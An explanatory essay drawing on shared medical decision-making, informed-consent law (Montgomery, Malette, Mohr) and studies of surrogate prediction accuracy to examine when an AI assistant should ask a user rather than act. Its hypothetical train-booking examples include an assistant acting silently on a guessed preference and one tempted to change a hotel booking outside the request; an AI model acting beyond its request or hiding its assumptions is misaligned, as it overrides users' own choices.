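# When an AI assistant should ask rather than act: evidence from shared medical decision-making

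## What is shared decision-making, and how does it resemble an AI assistant's choice to ask or act?

Shared decision-making is a process in which a clinician and a patient choose a test or treatment together. The clinician explains the options and the likely benefits and harms of each, and the patient says which of those benefits and harms matter to them and how much. Doctors adopted this approach slowly. For a very long time they made the decisions themselves, and then for a much shorter period they disclosed the risks and asked patients to sign a consent form.

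AI assistants, programs that answer requests and carry out tasks for people, raise a similar problem. Suppose a user tells an assistant to book a train to Edinburgh on Friday, but doesn't mention the time, the price or whether the plans might change. Even with the whole timetable, the assistant must either guess what the user wants from the trip or ask. Doctors have long been in roughly the same position, and researchers have closely studied what happens when doctors ask patients what they want and when they don't.

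### From doctors deciding to deciding together

For most of its history, the medical profession saw little reason to consult patients. The US President's Commission for the Study of Ethical Problems in Medicine, in *Making Health Care Decisions* (1982), traced this attitude to the Hippocratic writings, which advise the physician to work calmly, "concealing most things from the patient while you are attending to him". Codes of ethics took the same view through the nineteenth century and into the twentieth. Doctors did sometimes respect a patient's wishes, but according to the Commission, this was largely because their treatments were weak, dangerous and hard to force on someone who resisted. This arrangement, in which the doctor decides based on what the doctor believes is in the patient's interest, is usually called paternalism.

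The courts pushed in another direction. English common law already counted unwanted touching as battery, and in 1914 the New York judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that every sane adult "has a right to determine what shall be done with his own body". The Commission pointed out that the case had nothing to do with what a patient needs to know in order to use this right, and that the patient lost. A California court did not use the phrase "informed consent" until 1957, when judges were beginning to require an explanation as well as the patient's agreement. Courts and legislatures have argued about the extent of this duty to explain ever since.

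Informed consent moved information only from physician to patient. Childress and Childress (2020), in *What Does the Evolution From Informed Consent to Shared Decision Making Teach*, identify this as the flaw that led to shared decision-making. They say the doctrine focused on what the physician disclosed and neglected what the patient understood. In the Commission's survey, most physicians described informed consent in a way that did not require them to learn anything about the patient. Asked what the term meant to them, 59% mentioned telling patients about their condition and treatment, but only 14% mentioned alternative treatments, and 9% mentioned the patient making a choice or stating a preference.

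Changes in medicine had meanwhile made this matter more. Doctors who once had a single treatment to offer now had several, which differed in side effects, intrusiveness and how they affected the rest of a patient's life. The Commission concluded that what is medically "indicated" depends on the needs and values of the particular patient. It favored a conversation in which doctor and patient each contribute what the other lacks, and rejected both paternalism and what it called patient sovereignty, in which the doctor provides information and then does what the patient says. It also allowed for patients who want less discussion. For example, a patient who has trusted the same physician for years may ask that physician to go ahead as he or she thinks best.

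Medical practice has followed these principles unevenly. *The Role of Health Care Communication in Treatment Outcomes* reports that physicians in data from the 1960s relied mainly on pronouncements such as "Take this to the chemist". They now recommend treatment in a wider range of ways, most of which give the patient more opportunity to respond. But *Shared Decision-Making Strategies for Best Care* (Alston, Berger and colleagues, 2014) found that, in the three decades since the Commission's report, the principles had spread much faster than the behaviour. In one survey it cites, fewer than half of patients said a practitioner had asked about their goals and preferences.

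### A shared consultation, step by step

The case for sharing a decision is clearest when the choice is preference-sensitive, meaning that the options are reasonable and the best one depends on what the person values. Setting a broken arm is not preference-sensitive, and Alston and colleagues use it as their example of a treatment with such clear benefits and so few downsides that almost everyone would agree to it.

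By contrast, *Shared Decision Making* (Elwyn, Frosch and colleagues, 2012) illustrates its model of the consultation with a hypothetical patient, Katherine, who is 67 and has early breast cancer. She is a widow, lives alone in the country and doesn't drive. She can have a lumpectomy, which removes the tumour and keeps the breast, followed by radiotherapy, or a mastectomy, which removes the breast. Survival is the same either way, so the choice depends on how much she would mind losing a breast compared with making repeated trips to a radiotherapy unit, which a surgeon can't learn from a scan.

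Alston and colleagues, however, find the category of preference-sensitive decisions hard to define and harder to apply. They propose that patients should by default get a say in every medical decision that affects their health, money or quality of life. Their concern has some merit, because the expert judges which decisions need a question before asking anyone. But a rule that broad would be unworkable for an AI assistant, since almost every small choice it makes has some effect on somebody's time or money. The category is worth keeping as long as one remembers that classifying a decision as preference-sensitive or not is already a guess about the other person.

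Elwyn, Durand and colleagues (2017), in *A three-talk model for shared decision making*, break the consultation into three kinds of talk.

In team talk, the clinician tells Katherine that there is a choice, offers to support her in making it and asks about her goals. The suggested wording is "Let's work as a team to make a decision that suits you best." This step should produce choice awareness, which means knowing that there is a choice and that one's own view matters. Pieterse, Brandes and colleagues (2021), in *Fostering Patient Choice Awareness and Presenting Treatment Options Neutrally*, observe that patients often expect the clinician to know the best option, and that clinicians often leave the step out. The designers of the three-talk model also left it out of a draft, and put it back after one commentator complained that the draft had lost the essential point "that there is a decision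 to be made".

Option talk comes next. The clinician compares the alternatives and explains the harms and benefits of each, including how likely they are. A decision aid can help. This is a leaflet, video or program that states the choice, gives the options with their benefits and harms, and, unlike an ordinary information sheet, helps people clarify their values. *Current Status and Future Prospects for Shared Decision Making* describes an aid for people with worn knees that ranked eight characteristics by their importance to the patient and showed the result as a bar graph, with longer bars for those that mattered more.

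In decision talk, which comes next, the clinician says, "Tell me what matters most to you for this decision." Finding out someone's preferences by asking them is called elicitation. Katherine might say that she dreads the journeys, or that she would put up with any number of them to keep her breast. The clinician can still advise her, and is expected to draw on experience to guide the choice, but can now base that advice on her preferences.

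The 2012 version of the model depicts shared decision-making as a move from initial preferences to informed ones, on the grounds that people can't tell what is important to them until they know what the options involve. Katherine may favour the lumpectomy until she hears about the radiotherapy. So the revised model has the clinician ask twice, about broad goals at the start and about this particular choice after explaining the options. They can return to earlier steps, and the process can take several visits.

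Elwyn and colleagues developed their model of shared decision-making using feedback from three groups. They took comments from 19 invited experts, then collected 153 completed survey responses, 7 of them from people who identified themselves mainly as patients. They then sought the views of 316 practising doctors, 59% of whom agreed that the model could help in clinical practice. This feedback shows moderate agreement among professionals about what a good consultation looks like, but it doesn't test whether such consultations lead to better outcomes. There is also no agreed definition of shared decision-making behind the model, although Pieterse and colleagues note that the competing models have elements in common.

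### Four responses to an incomplete request

A clarifying question is one an AI assistant asks the user before it answers or acts. It counts as elicitation in the sense above only if it is about the user's preferences ("Would you rather leave later or pay less?") rather than a fact ("Do you mean this Friday or next?"). Doctors ask both kinds of question, such as whether a patient is allergic to penicillin or whether she minds losing a breast, and the work on shared decision-making applies mostly to questions about preferences.

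Faced with the request for a train, an assistant has four basic responses, and each has a rough counterpart in the consulting room.

| Response | With the train to Edinburgh | In a consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Act silently | Buys the cheapest ticket, for 6:10 in the morning, and reports that the train is booked | The doctor treats without mentioning that there was a choice |
| Act and state the assumption | Buys the same ticket, and adds that it went by price and can exchange the ticket until Thursday | The doctor decides, explains the decision and leaves the patient free to object |
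| Recommend and seek confirmation | Suggests the 9:00, which costs more but allows a night's sleep, and waits for a yes | The doctor proposes one treatment and waits for agreement |
| Ask an open question | Asks what matters most about the journey before choosing anything | The doctor asks what matters most to the patient |

Doctors' actual wording doesn't fit so neatly into four categories. In *Exploring how patients respond to GP recommendations for mental health treatment*, Ford, Thomas and colleagues (2019) sorted 33 recommendations of antidepressants or talking therapy, taken from recorded consultations in the west of England, into five forms. A pronouncement ("I'll start you on X") gives the patient no choice. A proposal ("How about we start X?") invites the patient to go along with the doctor's idea. A suggestion ("Would you like to try X?") and an offer ("Do you want me to give you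 X?") both leave the decision to the patient, but an offer conveys less support for the treatment from the doctor. An assertion ("There are medications that might help") only mentions that a treatment exists. The GPs used all five forms, and none accounted for more than about a quarter of the recommendations.

The proposal is the same as recommending and seeking confirmation. The pronouncement is harder to classify, because the patient hears what is about to happen but not that there were alternatives. An assistant that reports "I've booked the 6:10" is doing much the same thing. To move from the first row of the table to the second, it would also have to say that it chose that train for its price and that there were others. In clinical terms, it would have to create choice awareness, even if only after the fact.

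Medical ethicists call the clinical version of that second row informed non-dissent. The doctor works out the best course in light of the patient's values, explains it fully, and goes ahead unless the patient or family objects. Silence counts as agreement, so the arrangement is honest only if the person knows this. The same condition applies to an assistant. If it states its assumption in the last line of a long reply and the user never reads that far, the user is no better off than if it had acted without stating it.

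All five of Ford and colleagues' forms start from a treatment the doctor already has in mind, so the patient's answer shows what the patient thinks of that treatment and perhaps not much else. An open question, which is not among the five, can bring out more, but the person answering needs some idea of the trade-offs. The three-talk model deals with this by putting option talk before decision talk. An assistant that begins with "What are your preferences for this trip?" skips to decision talk, and a user who doesn't know that the cheap tickets all leave before seven can't give it a useful answer.

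### Where the comparison breaks down

The medical research described so far is about people talking to clinicians, so applying it to AI assistants is an inference. Several differences between the two settings weaken that inference.

The two cases probably differ most in the number and gravity of the decisions. A patient like Katherine faces a few large decisions in the course of an illness. It would be negligent not to consult a patient before a mastectomy, and an extra ten minutes of talk is little time to spend before an operation nobody can reverse. An assistant working through an ordinary task may meet dozens of choices in an hour, most of them so trivial, like naming a file, that asking would be absurd. Clinicians also cite lack of time as a barrier to shared decision-making, and they largely mean their own time, whereas an assistant that asks too much uses up the user's attention.

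An assistant can also often undo what it did, for example by restoring the old version of a document or exchanging a ticket. This makes acting first and stating the assumption far easier to defend than it would be in surgery. The difference is one of degree, because doctors can stop a drug that doesn't suit the patient, and some of an assistant's actions are hard to reverse, such as sending emails, spending money or deleting things for good.

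To avoid asking, an assistant can also check the user's calendar or see which trains they took last time, if the user has given it access. Katherine's surgeon can't look up how she would feel about losing a breast, because Katherine has never faced the question. Past behaviour helps most with choices that repeat, which are more common in an assistant's work than in a surgeon's.

Clinicians have a legal duty to ask, which developed through lawsuits by patients injured when treatment went wrong. Some of their asking is therefore self-protection. The Commission warned against treating consent as a ritual of reciting a form, which suggests that the ritual was common. Evidence about consent in hospitals mixes questions doctors ask to learn something with questions they ask to protect themselves, and only the first kind is useful to an AI assistant.

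Finally, patients may be ill or frightened. Emanuel and Emanuel, in *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (1992), describe the worry that the relationship is unbalanced because the patient is sick and looking for security. Elwyn and colleagues write that some patients grow anxious when they hear there are alternatives, and fear that the doctor will leave them to decide alone. The review *Communication Processes Related to Decision-Making in Medication Management* found that many older people felt unable to take part because they lacked knowledge or because illness had left them vulnerable, and that others thought questioning a clinician would damage the relationship. Someone booking a train has none of these troubles and can tell an assistant to stop asking. But people also ask assistants about symptoms, debts and divorces, and those users may be more like patients than like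 someone booking a train.

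## When may a clinician act without asking?

A doctor nearly always needs the patient's consent, but can often get it with very little conversation. Judges and medical ethicists have argued for more than a century over how much conversation a decision needs, and over the few situations in which a doctor may act without any. The legal rules come mostly from disputes in which a patient thought the doctor had misjudged this.

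### Sorting decisions by risk and certainty

Whitney, McGuire and McCullough (2004), in *A Typology of Shared Decision Making, Informed Consent, and Simple Consent*, place medical decisions on two scales, risk and certainty. Risk is the chance of serious or irreversible harm from treating or not treating. Certainty is high when one option is clearly best and low when two or more are medically reasonable. Combining the high and low ends of the two scales gives four kinds of decision.

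| | One option is clearly best | Two or more options are reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| **High risk** | A gunshot wound to the abdomen: informed consent | Early breast cancer: informed consent and shared decision-making |
| **Low risk** | Low potassium in a patient taking a diuretic: simple consent | Raised cholesterol: simple consent and shared decision-making |

In "A Typology of Shared Decision Making, Informed Consent, and Simple Consent," the kind of consent depends on the risk. Informed consent requires the doctor to explain the risks and benefits of the treatment and its alternatives, including no treatment, and the patient to agree explicitly. Simple consent requires only an explanation followed by agreement or refusal, and a patient can agree by filling the prescription. According to the paper, a full discussion of risks would waste time when the problem is a rash caused by a nickel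 ring.

Certainty about the best treatment determines whether there is a choice to share. A man with a gunshot wound can refuse surgery, and if he is stable the surgeon should warn him about bleeding, infection and a possible colostomy, but the surgeon has no second good treatment to offer. The man with raised cholesterol can change his habits alone or combine that with a drug. His decision is much smaller, but it is just as much his to make. According to the paper, "Consent is always required, but informed consent is not." For the patient with low potassium, someone from the doctor's office can simply phone to say that the dose is going down and why. This is close to an assistant acting and stating its assumption, since the patient can still object.

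The scheme is less precise than the table suggests. Its working definition of high risk is circular, because an intervention counts as high risk if the doctor seeks informed consent for it. Researchers also disagree about the left-hand column. Moulton, Moulton and colleagues (2020), in *Can Consent to Participate in Clinical Research Involve Shared Decision Making?*, want shared decision-making in every clinical decision, whereas Whitney, Holmes-Rovner and colleagues, in *Beyond shared decision making*, hold that the popular models fit only decisions with more than one option. The second view seems right as far as it goes, since nobody can share a choice that doesn't exist. But the doctor usually judges whether there is a choice, just as with preference-sensitive decisions.

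### Which risks must the doctor mention?

The UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) shows how that judgement can go wrong. In 1999 Nadine Montgomery, who was diabetic and just over five feet tall, was expecting her first baby. Diabetic mothers had a 9 to 10% risk of shoulder dystocia, an emergency in which the baby's shoulders are too wide to pass through the pelvis. The risk of lasting harm to the baby was far lower: about 1 in 500 for a nerve injury to the arm and less than 1 in 1,000 for cerebral palsy or death.

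Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, told her the baby was large but did not mention the risk of shoulder dystocia. McLellan testified that if she raised it with diabetic patients, "everyone would ask for a caesarean section", which she thought was not in mothers' interests. The baby's shoulders got stuck, and he was short of oxygen during the 12 minutes it took to deliver him. He was left with cerebral palsy and a paralysed arm, both of which a planned caesarean would have prevented.

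The Scottish courts found for the health board, largely because a responsible body of doctors would also not have mentioned the risk. The Supreme Court rejected that standard for advice about risk because how much risk to run is the patient's decision and doesn't depend on medical expertise alone. Doctors must now take reasonable care to make patients aware of any material risk in the treatment they recommend, and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant, or if the doctor knows, or ought to know, that this particular patient would. The judges took the second part of this test from an Australian case in which a patient who was already blind in one eye faced a risk of blindness in the other.

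The judges declined to set a percentage above which a risk becomes material, because this also depends on what the patient hopes to gain and what the alternatives are. In Montgomery's case, McLellan testified that she had kept quiet because she expected the information to change the decision, which the judges took as evidence that the risk mattered to patients. Montgomery had also said more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. The trial judge thought she should have asked about specific risks, but a patient who has never heard of shoulder dystocia is unlikely to ask about it. Lady Hale, one of the seven judges, suspected that McLellan preferred vaginal birth partly on moral grounds.

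### Emergencies, waiver and therapeutic privilege

Doctors may skip the discussion in an emergency. The Ontario Court of Appeal's *Malette v. Shulman* (1990) quotes a textbook's three conditions: the patient can't decide and nobody with authority to decide for them is available; waiting for consent would risk death or serious injury; and a reasonable person would agree to the treatment, and this patient probably would too.

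The last condition makes the exception a guess about the patient's wishes, so evidence of those wishes can defeat it. Georgette Malette arrived at hospital unconscious and bleeding heavily after a car crash, with a signed card in her purse refusing blood transfusions because she was a Jehovah's Witness. Dr Shulman read the card, doubted that it reflected her current views and gave her blood anyway. The trial judge thought he might well have saved her life. He still had to pay her $20,000, and the appeal court agreed, because he had no rational basis in the evidence for his doubt. (How far doctors should rely on instructions written in advance is a larger question than this one card.)

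Patients can also waive the discussion, and some do prefer to leave things to the doctor. Under *Montgomery*, a doctor need not describe the risks to a patient who makes it clear that she would rather not hear them. The doctor has to judge whether she means it, but the UK Supreme Court said this judgement takes no medical expertise. Failing to ask questions is not a waiver, as Montgomery's case shows.

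Therapeutic privilege, which allows a doctor to withhold information that would seriously damage the patient's health, is more contentious. The Hippocratic writers justified concealing things from patients in much the same way, saying that many had got worse on hearing about their condition. The Supreme Court kept the exception but warned doctors not to use it to prevent a choice they consider unwise. Jerjes, Mahil and Upile (2011), in *English law for the surgeon I*, also insist on strong reasons related to the particular patient's welfare. Hadskis (2018), in *A Critique of Canadian Jurisprudence on the Therapeutic Privilege Exception*, criticises how Canada's courts have dealt with the exception.

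Patients can't object when a doctor withholds information they don't know exists. A doctor who expects a patient to make a bad decision can also easily come to see the information itself as harmful, which is close to what McLellan did. Of the exceptions, this one is the least useful as a model for an AI assistant.

### When the surgeon finds something unexpected

Sometimes a surgeon finds a reason to do another operation while the patient is under anaesthetic for the one they agreed to. Courts have disagreed about whether the surgeon may go ahead without asking, and the facts that influenced their decisions are more useful than the verdicts.

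In *Mohr v. Williams* (1905), a woman agreed to surgery on her right ear. Once she was unconscious, the surgeon examined her left ear properly for the first time, found it in worse condition and operated on it instead. The operation was skilful, but she sued him for battery, and the Minnesota Supreme Court let her claim proceed. Her agreement authorised him to operate "to the extent of the consent given, but no further", and the evidence did not establish an emergency. The surgeon argued that her family doctor had been present and raised no objection, but she had brought that doctor to calm her nerves, and nothing showed that he had authority to change the plan. The court said that a jury should take the benefit of the operation into account in setting damages, and it upheld an order for a new trial because the first jury's award of $14,322.50 was excessive.

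In *Murray v McMurchy*, a 1949 case from British Columbia summarised by Case Judgments, a surgeon found fibroid tumours in a woman's uterus during a caesarean. He tied her fallopian tubes without asking her because another pregnancy might be dangerous. The court held him liable. Jerjes and colleagues explain that he may have meant well, but the danger lay in the future and he could have waited to ask her.

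They contrast this with *Marshall v Curry*, a 1933 Nova Scotia case in which a surgeon removed a diseased testicle while repairing a hernia. The surgeon said the repair could not succeed otherwise, and the court accepted that the removal was necessary. *No waiver necessary for a medical emergency*, a short legal note, adds that neither the surgeon nor the patient had foreseen the problem, and that the surgeon acted to protect the patient's health and possibly his life.

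Urgency explains the difference between those two Canadian cases fairly well, but it doesn't explain the ruling in *Phoebe G. Kennedy v. Dr. Fountain Parrott* (1956). A surgeon in North Carolina was removing a woman's appendix when he found enlarged cysts on her left ovary, each slightly less than an inch across, and punctured them. The cysts were potentially dangerous, but nobody suggested that they were an immediate threat to her life. The state's supreme court excused him largely because, to get consent, he would have had to either leave her unconscious on the table while he looked for a relative with authority to give it, or close the incision and tell her about the cysts when she woke, leaving her to face another operation.

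The court also read her original consent broadly. For a major internal operation, it would treat consent as general "in the absence of proof to the contrary", so the surgeon could deal with any disease he found in the area of the incision. This reading applied only while the patient couldn't answer and nobody with authority to answer for her was immediately available.

The drawbacks of waiting don't explain everything either, since waiting in *Murray* would also have meant a second operation if the woman had wanted her tubes tied. The difference may be that hardly anyone wants to keep an enlarged cyst, while whether to have another child is a deeply personal decision. The judges didn't put it in those terms, but the choice in *Murray* was preference-sensitive and the one in *Kennedy* mostly wasn't. *Medical negligence*, a legal review for doctors, describes a 2008 Indian case that fits the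 same pattern. A woman had consented to a diagnostic procedure, and the surgeon removed her uterus and ovaries while she was unconscious. Her mother had agreed, but the court held that this consent was not valid and that the surgeon should have waited for the patient to wake.

No single rule explains every ruling. *Legal Notes for Institutional Workers* (1913) reports a New Jersey case in which a surgeon set out to repair a hernia on the left, found a worse one on the right and repaired that instead. The facts closely resemble those of *Mohr*, which involved ears, yet the higher court set aside the patient's damages. Surgeons can also face liability whether or not they act. An English patient won £20,000 after a surgeon replacing a leaky breast implant found disease around it and performed a mastectomy, but Jerjes and colleagues note that leaving the diseased tissue might arguably have breached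 the surgeon's duty too.

### What an assistant could check in the middle of a task

Applying these judges' reasoning to an AI assistant is inference, because none of them was considering software. Suppose an assistant is booking the Friday train to Edinburgh and notices that the user's hotel reservation starts on Saturday. Changing the reservation to start on Friday might correct a mistake, or the user might be planning to stay with a friend that night.

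The scope of the request is probably the easiest thing for the assistant to check, because it can reread what the user wrote. If the user asked only for a train, booking a hotel is outside the request, just as operating on the other ear was outside the patient's consent. The assistant can also look for an earlier instruction that rules the action out, as Dr Shulman could read the card on which Malette refused blood transfusions.

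The assistant can often check urgency too, such as whether a fare expires at midnight or the hotel stops accepting changes at six. It should be a little sceptical, since a booking site may display "only one room left" to hurry people.

The comparison with surgery is weaker when it comes to the harm done by waiting, and the difference mostly favours asking. The *Kennedy* court relaxed the old rule because anaesthesia had made patients unreachable. Before that, surgeons operated on conscious patients in the patients' own homes, and the law required surgeons to consult them because they could. A user who is awake and one message away is more like those earlier patients. The assistant can usually book the train and wait for the user's reply before booking the hotel. If the user has gone to bed and left the assistant working, *Kennedy* becomes more relevant, though many doubtful steps can still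 wait until morning.

Without asking, the assistant can't check whether this user would mind. It can look at past behaviour, but it is still making the same guess as the emergency doctor.

### Do these rules track liability or benefit?

A serious objection to taking any of this as guidance is that courts decide who pays, which is different from deciding when asking a question does someone good. The operation in *Mohr* was generally beneficial. In his commentary on *Malette v. Shulman*, Siebrasse objects that the doctor had to pay for, in effect, saving his patient's life. Judges also see only the patients who were unhappy enough to sue, so they learn little about the times a doctor guessed correctly and nobody complained.

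It is also unclear whether stricter rules change what doctors do. Robertson (1991), in *Informed Consent Ten Years Later*, analysed 117 Canadian cases that followed a major 1980 ruling on informed consent and concluded that the ruling's effect on medical practice was still unclear.

The Supreme Court answered some of this in *Montgomery*. It accepted that consultations are short and that doctors might become defensive, but thought a legal duty was needed to make hurried doctors stop and talk. A doctor who overwhelms a patient with technical detail, or routinely collects a signature, does not meet that duty by doing so. The court also suggested that patients who understood the risks might be less inclined to sue. Robertson's study is modestly reassuring about litigation, since he found that the Canadian ruling had very little effect on the number or severity of claims. The court's deeper answer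 was that "respect for the dignity of patients requires no less", which means that overriding patients can wrong them even when their health improves.

This is a good defence of the judges' choice of which facts to consider, because even someone who cared only about benefit would want to know whether a decision could wait, what harm the delay would do and what the person had already agreed to. It gives less support to any particular amount of asking, because the courts never measured whether patients did better when doctors consulted them. The emergency exception and the *Kennedy* rule also depend on a belief about what most patients would say if they could answer, and the judges based that belief largely on common sense.

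## How well can others guess what a person wants?

Researchers can test guesses about what a patient would have said by asking people what they want, asking someone else to predict their answers, and comparing the two. They have tested doctors and relatives this way, and more recently statistical models.

### What doctors think patients want

*Patients' Preferences Matter* (Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn, 2012), a report for the King's Fund, an English health charity, argues that a doctor needs both a medical diagnosis and a preference diagnosis before recommending a treatment. The report defines a preference diagnosis as the doctor's inference of what the patient would choose if fully informed, and calls a wrong inference a preference misdiagnosis.

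They illustrate it with two women who both have breast surgery they didn't need. Linda, who is 58, learns afterwards that somebody mixed up her biopsy results and she doesn't have cancer. The hospital investigates at once, and Linda considers suing. Susan, who is 78 and has heart failure, does have cancer. She dreads surgery, but her surgeon insists. Afterwards she talks to a friend of the same age who chose hormone therapy to slow the cancer because she thought something else would probably kill her first. Susan wishes she had done the same, but never mentions it again.

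Susan's surgeon therefore never finds out, which is why Mulley and colleagues call the error silent. An AI assistant could easily be in the same position. A user who gets a tolerable train to Edinburgh may never learn there was one they would have preferred, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence of how well the assistant guesses.

According to the report, doctors believe that 71% of patients with breast cancer rate keeping the breast as a top priority, but 7% of patients say they do. For living as long as possible, the figures among patients considering chemotherapy are 96% according to doctors and 59% according to patients. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (*BMJ*, 2012), by the same authors, repeats both comparisons.

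Clara Lee and others had a different aim in *Development of instruments to measure the quality of breast cancer treatment decisions* (2010), the paper Mulley and colleagues cite. They wanted to find out which facts and goals a questionnaire about these decisions should cover. *Decision Making About Breast Cancer Treatment* (Lee, Levin and Sepucha, 2008), a conference abstract, appears to describe the same survey. It reports that breast cancer survivors and healthcare providers rated a list of facts and goals by their importance to patients' decisions, and then each picked the three most important.

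The 71% is almost certainly the share of providers who put keeping the breast in their top three. For the decision about surgery, 14 providers and 15 patients replied, so 71% is ten providers and 7% is one patient. The chemotherapy figures also fit this reading, as 26 of 27 providers and 10 of 17 patients. Nobody estimated how many patients would put keeping the breast in their top three or made a prediction about a patient they had met.

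The gap is still too wide to be due to chance. But a survivor who cared a lot about keeping her breast, and slightly more about three other things, would count as not rating it a top priority. The survivors were also looking back, and some may have come to terms with losing a breast. The survey is decent evidence that providers and patients emphasise different things, but it doesn't measure how often a doctor misjudges a patient.

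The problem looks less serious in a larger survey. *Measuring decision quality* surveyed 440 women who had recently had breast cancer and found that 89% had received the treatment that matched their goals. This figure somewhat overstates how well doctors guess what patients want, since women may adjust their goals to fit the operation they had, and some had presumably told the surgeon what they wanted.

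Mulley and colleagues also describe a Canadian study in which expert physicians identified candidates for joint replacement from medical information alone. After a standard conversation about the options, only 8 to 15% of those candidates wanted the operation, so the medical facts were a very poor guide to what they would choose. Mulley and colleagues add that the use of one heart procedure varied nearly tenfold between areas of England. This is weaker evidence, because doctors who are unsure whether a treatment works will also differ in how often they use it.

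### Would the doctor choose the same thing?

One way to guess what someone wants is to ask oneself, "What would I do?" Mulley and colleagues warn doctors against this, and a review by Zhang, He and colleagues (2023), *Differences between physician and patient preferences for cancer treatments*, shows how it can go wrong. The review covers 37 studies that compared patients' preferences with doctors' own. The doctors were not predicting what patients wanted, so the review measures how much the two groups' preferences differ, but not how well doctors allow for the difference.

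Most of the studies were discrete choice experiments, in which people choose repeatedly between imaginary treatments that differ in features such as survival and side effects. Researchers work out from the choices how much each feature matters. When doctors and patients ranked a side effect differently, doctors ranked it higher in 25 of 38 cases. Patients more often gave the higher rank to the practicalities of treatment, such as how often they would need a dose (11 of 16 cases). Zhang and colleagues also conclude that patients care more than doctors about health benefits, but the evidence for this is thin, since patients ranked them higher in only 11 of 20 cases.

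The difference between patients' and doctors' preferences can change direction within a single study. In an American study of breast cancer, 42% of patients thought six months of chemotherapy worthwhile for one extra month of life, compared with 18% of doctors. When the gain was six months, slightly more doctors than patients thought it worthwhile (86% against 79%). A doctor who concluded from the first result that patients are more willing than doctors to accept chemotherapy would be wrong about the second.

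Patients also differ from one another more than doctors do. A Canadian study asked both groups how large a survival benefit would justify staying on a hormone-blocking drug for five years. More than 80% of doctors answered between 1% and 5%. Among patients, 30% would continue for a benefit below 1%, and 17% wanted more than 20%. Knowing what the average patient wants would help little in guessing what patients at either extreme want.

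### Relatives do better, but by how much?

Relatives know the particular patient, which ought to help them guess what the patient wants. When a patient can't decide, most American states direct clinicians to a surrogate, usually a close relative, who is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen.

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes a review of 16 studies that tested whether surrogates can predict which treatments a patient would want. Patients read hypothetical scenarios in which they could no longer make decisions and said which treatments they would want, and their surrogates separately predicted their answers. In one scenario, a stroke has left the patient in a coma and on a breathing machine, with little chance of waking, and the question is whether doctors should try to restart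 the heart if it stops. The studies used 151 scenarios and 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, which gave 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates were right about 68% of the time.

Surrogates whom patients had chosen themselves were no more accurate than the next of kin whom the law would have appointed. Discussing the patient's wishes with them didn't make surrogates more accurate either. Several studies found that doctors were even less accurate than surrogates.

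The 68% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how easy the questions were. A coin toss will answer a yes-or-no question correctly half the time, but if 95% of patients want a treatment, someone who always answers "yes" will be right 95% of the time without knowing anything about the patient.

In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2013), Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues interviewed 200 patients who had come to a Michigan emergency department for something other than a stroke, along with the relative or friend who was with them. Each pair considered four hypothetical decisions about stroke treatment, and the companion's answers matched the patient's 76.5% of the time.

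The table compares the companions with an imaginary guesser who predicts that every patient will give the answer most patients gave. The guesser's scores follow from Bryant and colleagues' counts.

| Choice | Companion matched the patient | Same guess for everyone | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% | 0.18 |
| The drug or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% | 0.07 |
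| The drug or a trial that assigns treatments 50:50 | 74% | 78.5% | 0.11 |
| The drug or a trial that shifts patients towards whichever treatment is doing better | 49% | 58% | −0.02 |

The imaginary guesser beats the companions every time, and is right in 81% of cases overall. It has an unfair advantage because it knows the majority's answer in advance. Still, many of the companions had known these patients for years, and this didn't put them ahead.

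Kappa, in the last column, is a common way of correcting for easy questions. It measures how far agreement exceeds what two people would reach by chance, as a share of the most they could have exceeded it by:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the first row, 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, and 195 companions said the patient would want it. If the companions had given those same answers at random, patient and companion would both have said "yes" in about 95.06% of pairs and "no" in about 0.06%, for chance agreement of about 95.1%. Actual agreement was 96%. Kappa is the 0.9 points of agreement above chance divided by the 4.9 points possible, or about 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Five patients would have refused the drug, and only one of their companions predicted it.

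Bryant and colleagues warn that kappa can also mislead, because when nearly everybody gives the same answer, its value depends on a handful of people. If the companions had recognised three of those five patients instead of one, kappa would have risen to nearly 0.5. They also report AC1, a measure that treats chance differently, which is 0.96 for the first decision and 0.63 for the third. For the fourth decision, AC1 is about zero as well, so the companions did no better than chance there.

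Raw agreement shows how many patients would get what they want if companions decided for them, and for the clot-dissolving drug nearly all would. Kappa comes closer to showing whether companions can tell when a patient wants something unusual, and on this evidence most could not. The companions didn't seem to realise this, since their average certainty that they had matched the patient fell only from 8.4 out of 10 on the first decision to 7.5 on the last, while their accuracy fell by almost half.

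These studies did not test AI assistants, but if the finding carries over, a high success rate does not prove that an assistant understands its users. An assistant that always buys the cheapest ticket might please nine travellers in ten but get it wrong for every traveller who would pay more to leave later. How often it identifies those travellers would be a more informative measure.

### Predicting patients from data

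Shalowitz and colleagues reasoned that if surrogates are only moderately accurate, a statistical rule might match them. They built a simple one from opinion surveys, such as a national poll in which 75% of 1,311 adults said they wouldn't want to be kept alive in a coma with no hope of recovery. The rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and doesn't want it otherwise.

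On the scenarios from the earlier studies that gave enough information, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. Both figures are well above the 68% in the full review, probably because these scenarios were easier. The rule used no information about the patient beyond the medical situation, so it is similar to the imaginary guesser in the stroke study.

A better version would use facts about the person. Shalowitz and colleagues imagine a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease who gets pneumonia. A computer would look up what similar people say they would want, and might report that 90% would refuse antibiotics. Annette Rid and David Wendler developed this idea into the Patient Preference Predictor, a proposed model that would use large surveys to link treatment preferences to characteristics such as age, religion and education. According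 to Funer and Hempeler's *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026), Rid and Wendler thought doctors could use the prediction as one input to a discussion with the family, or as a default. A weak default would apply unless the surrogate objected, while a strong default would apply unless there was a compelling reason to think it contradicted the patient's values.

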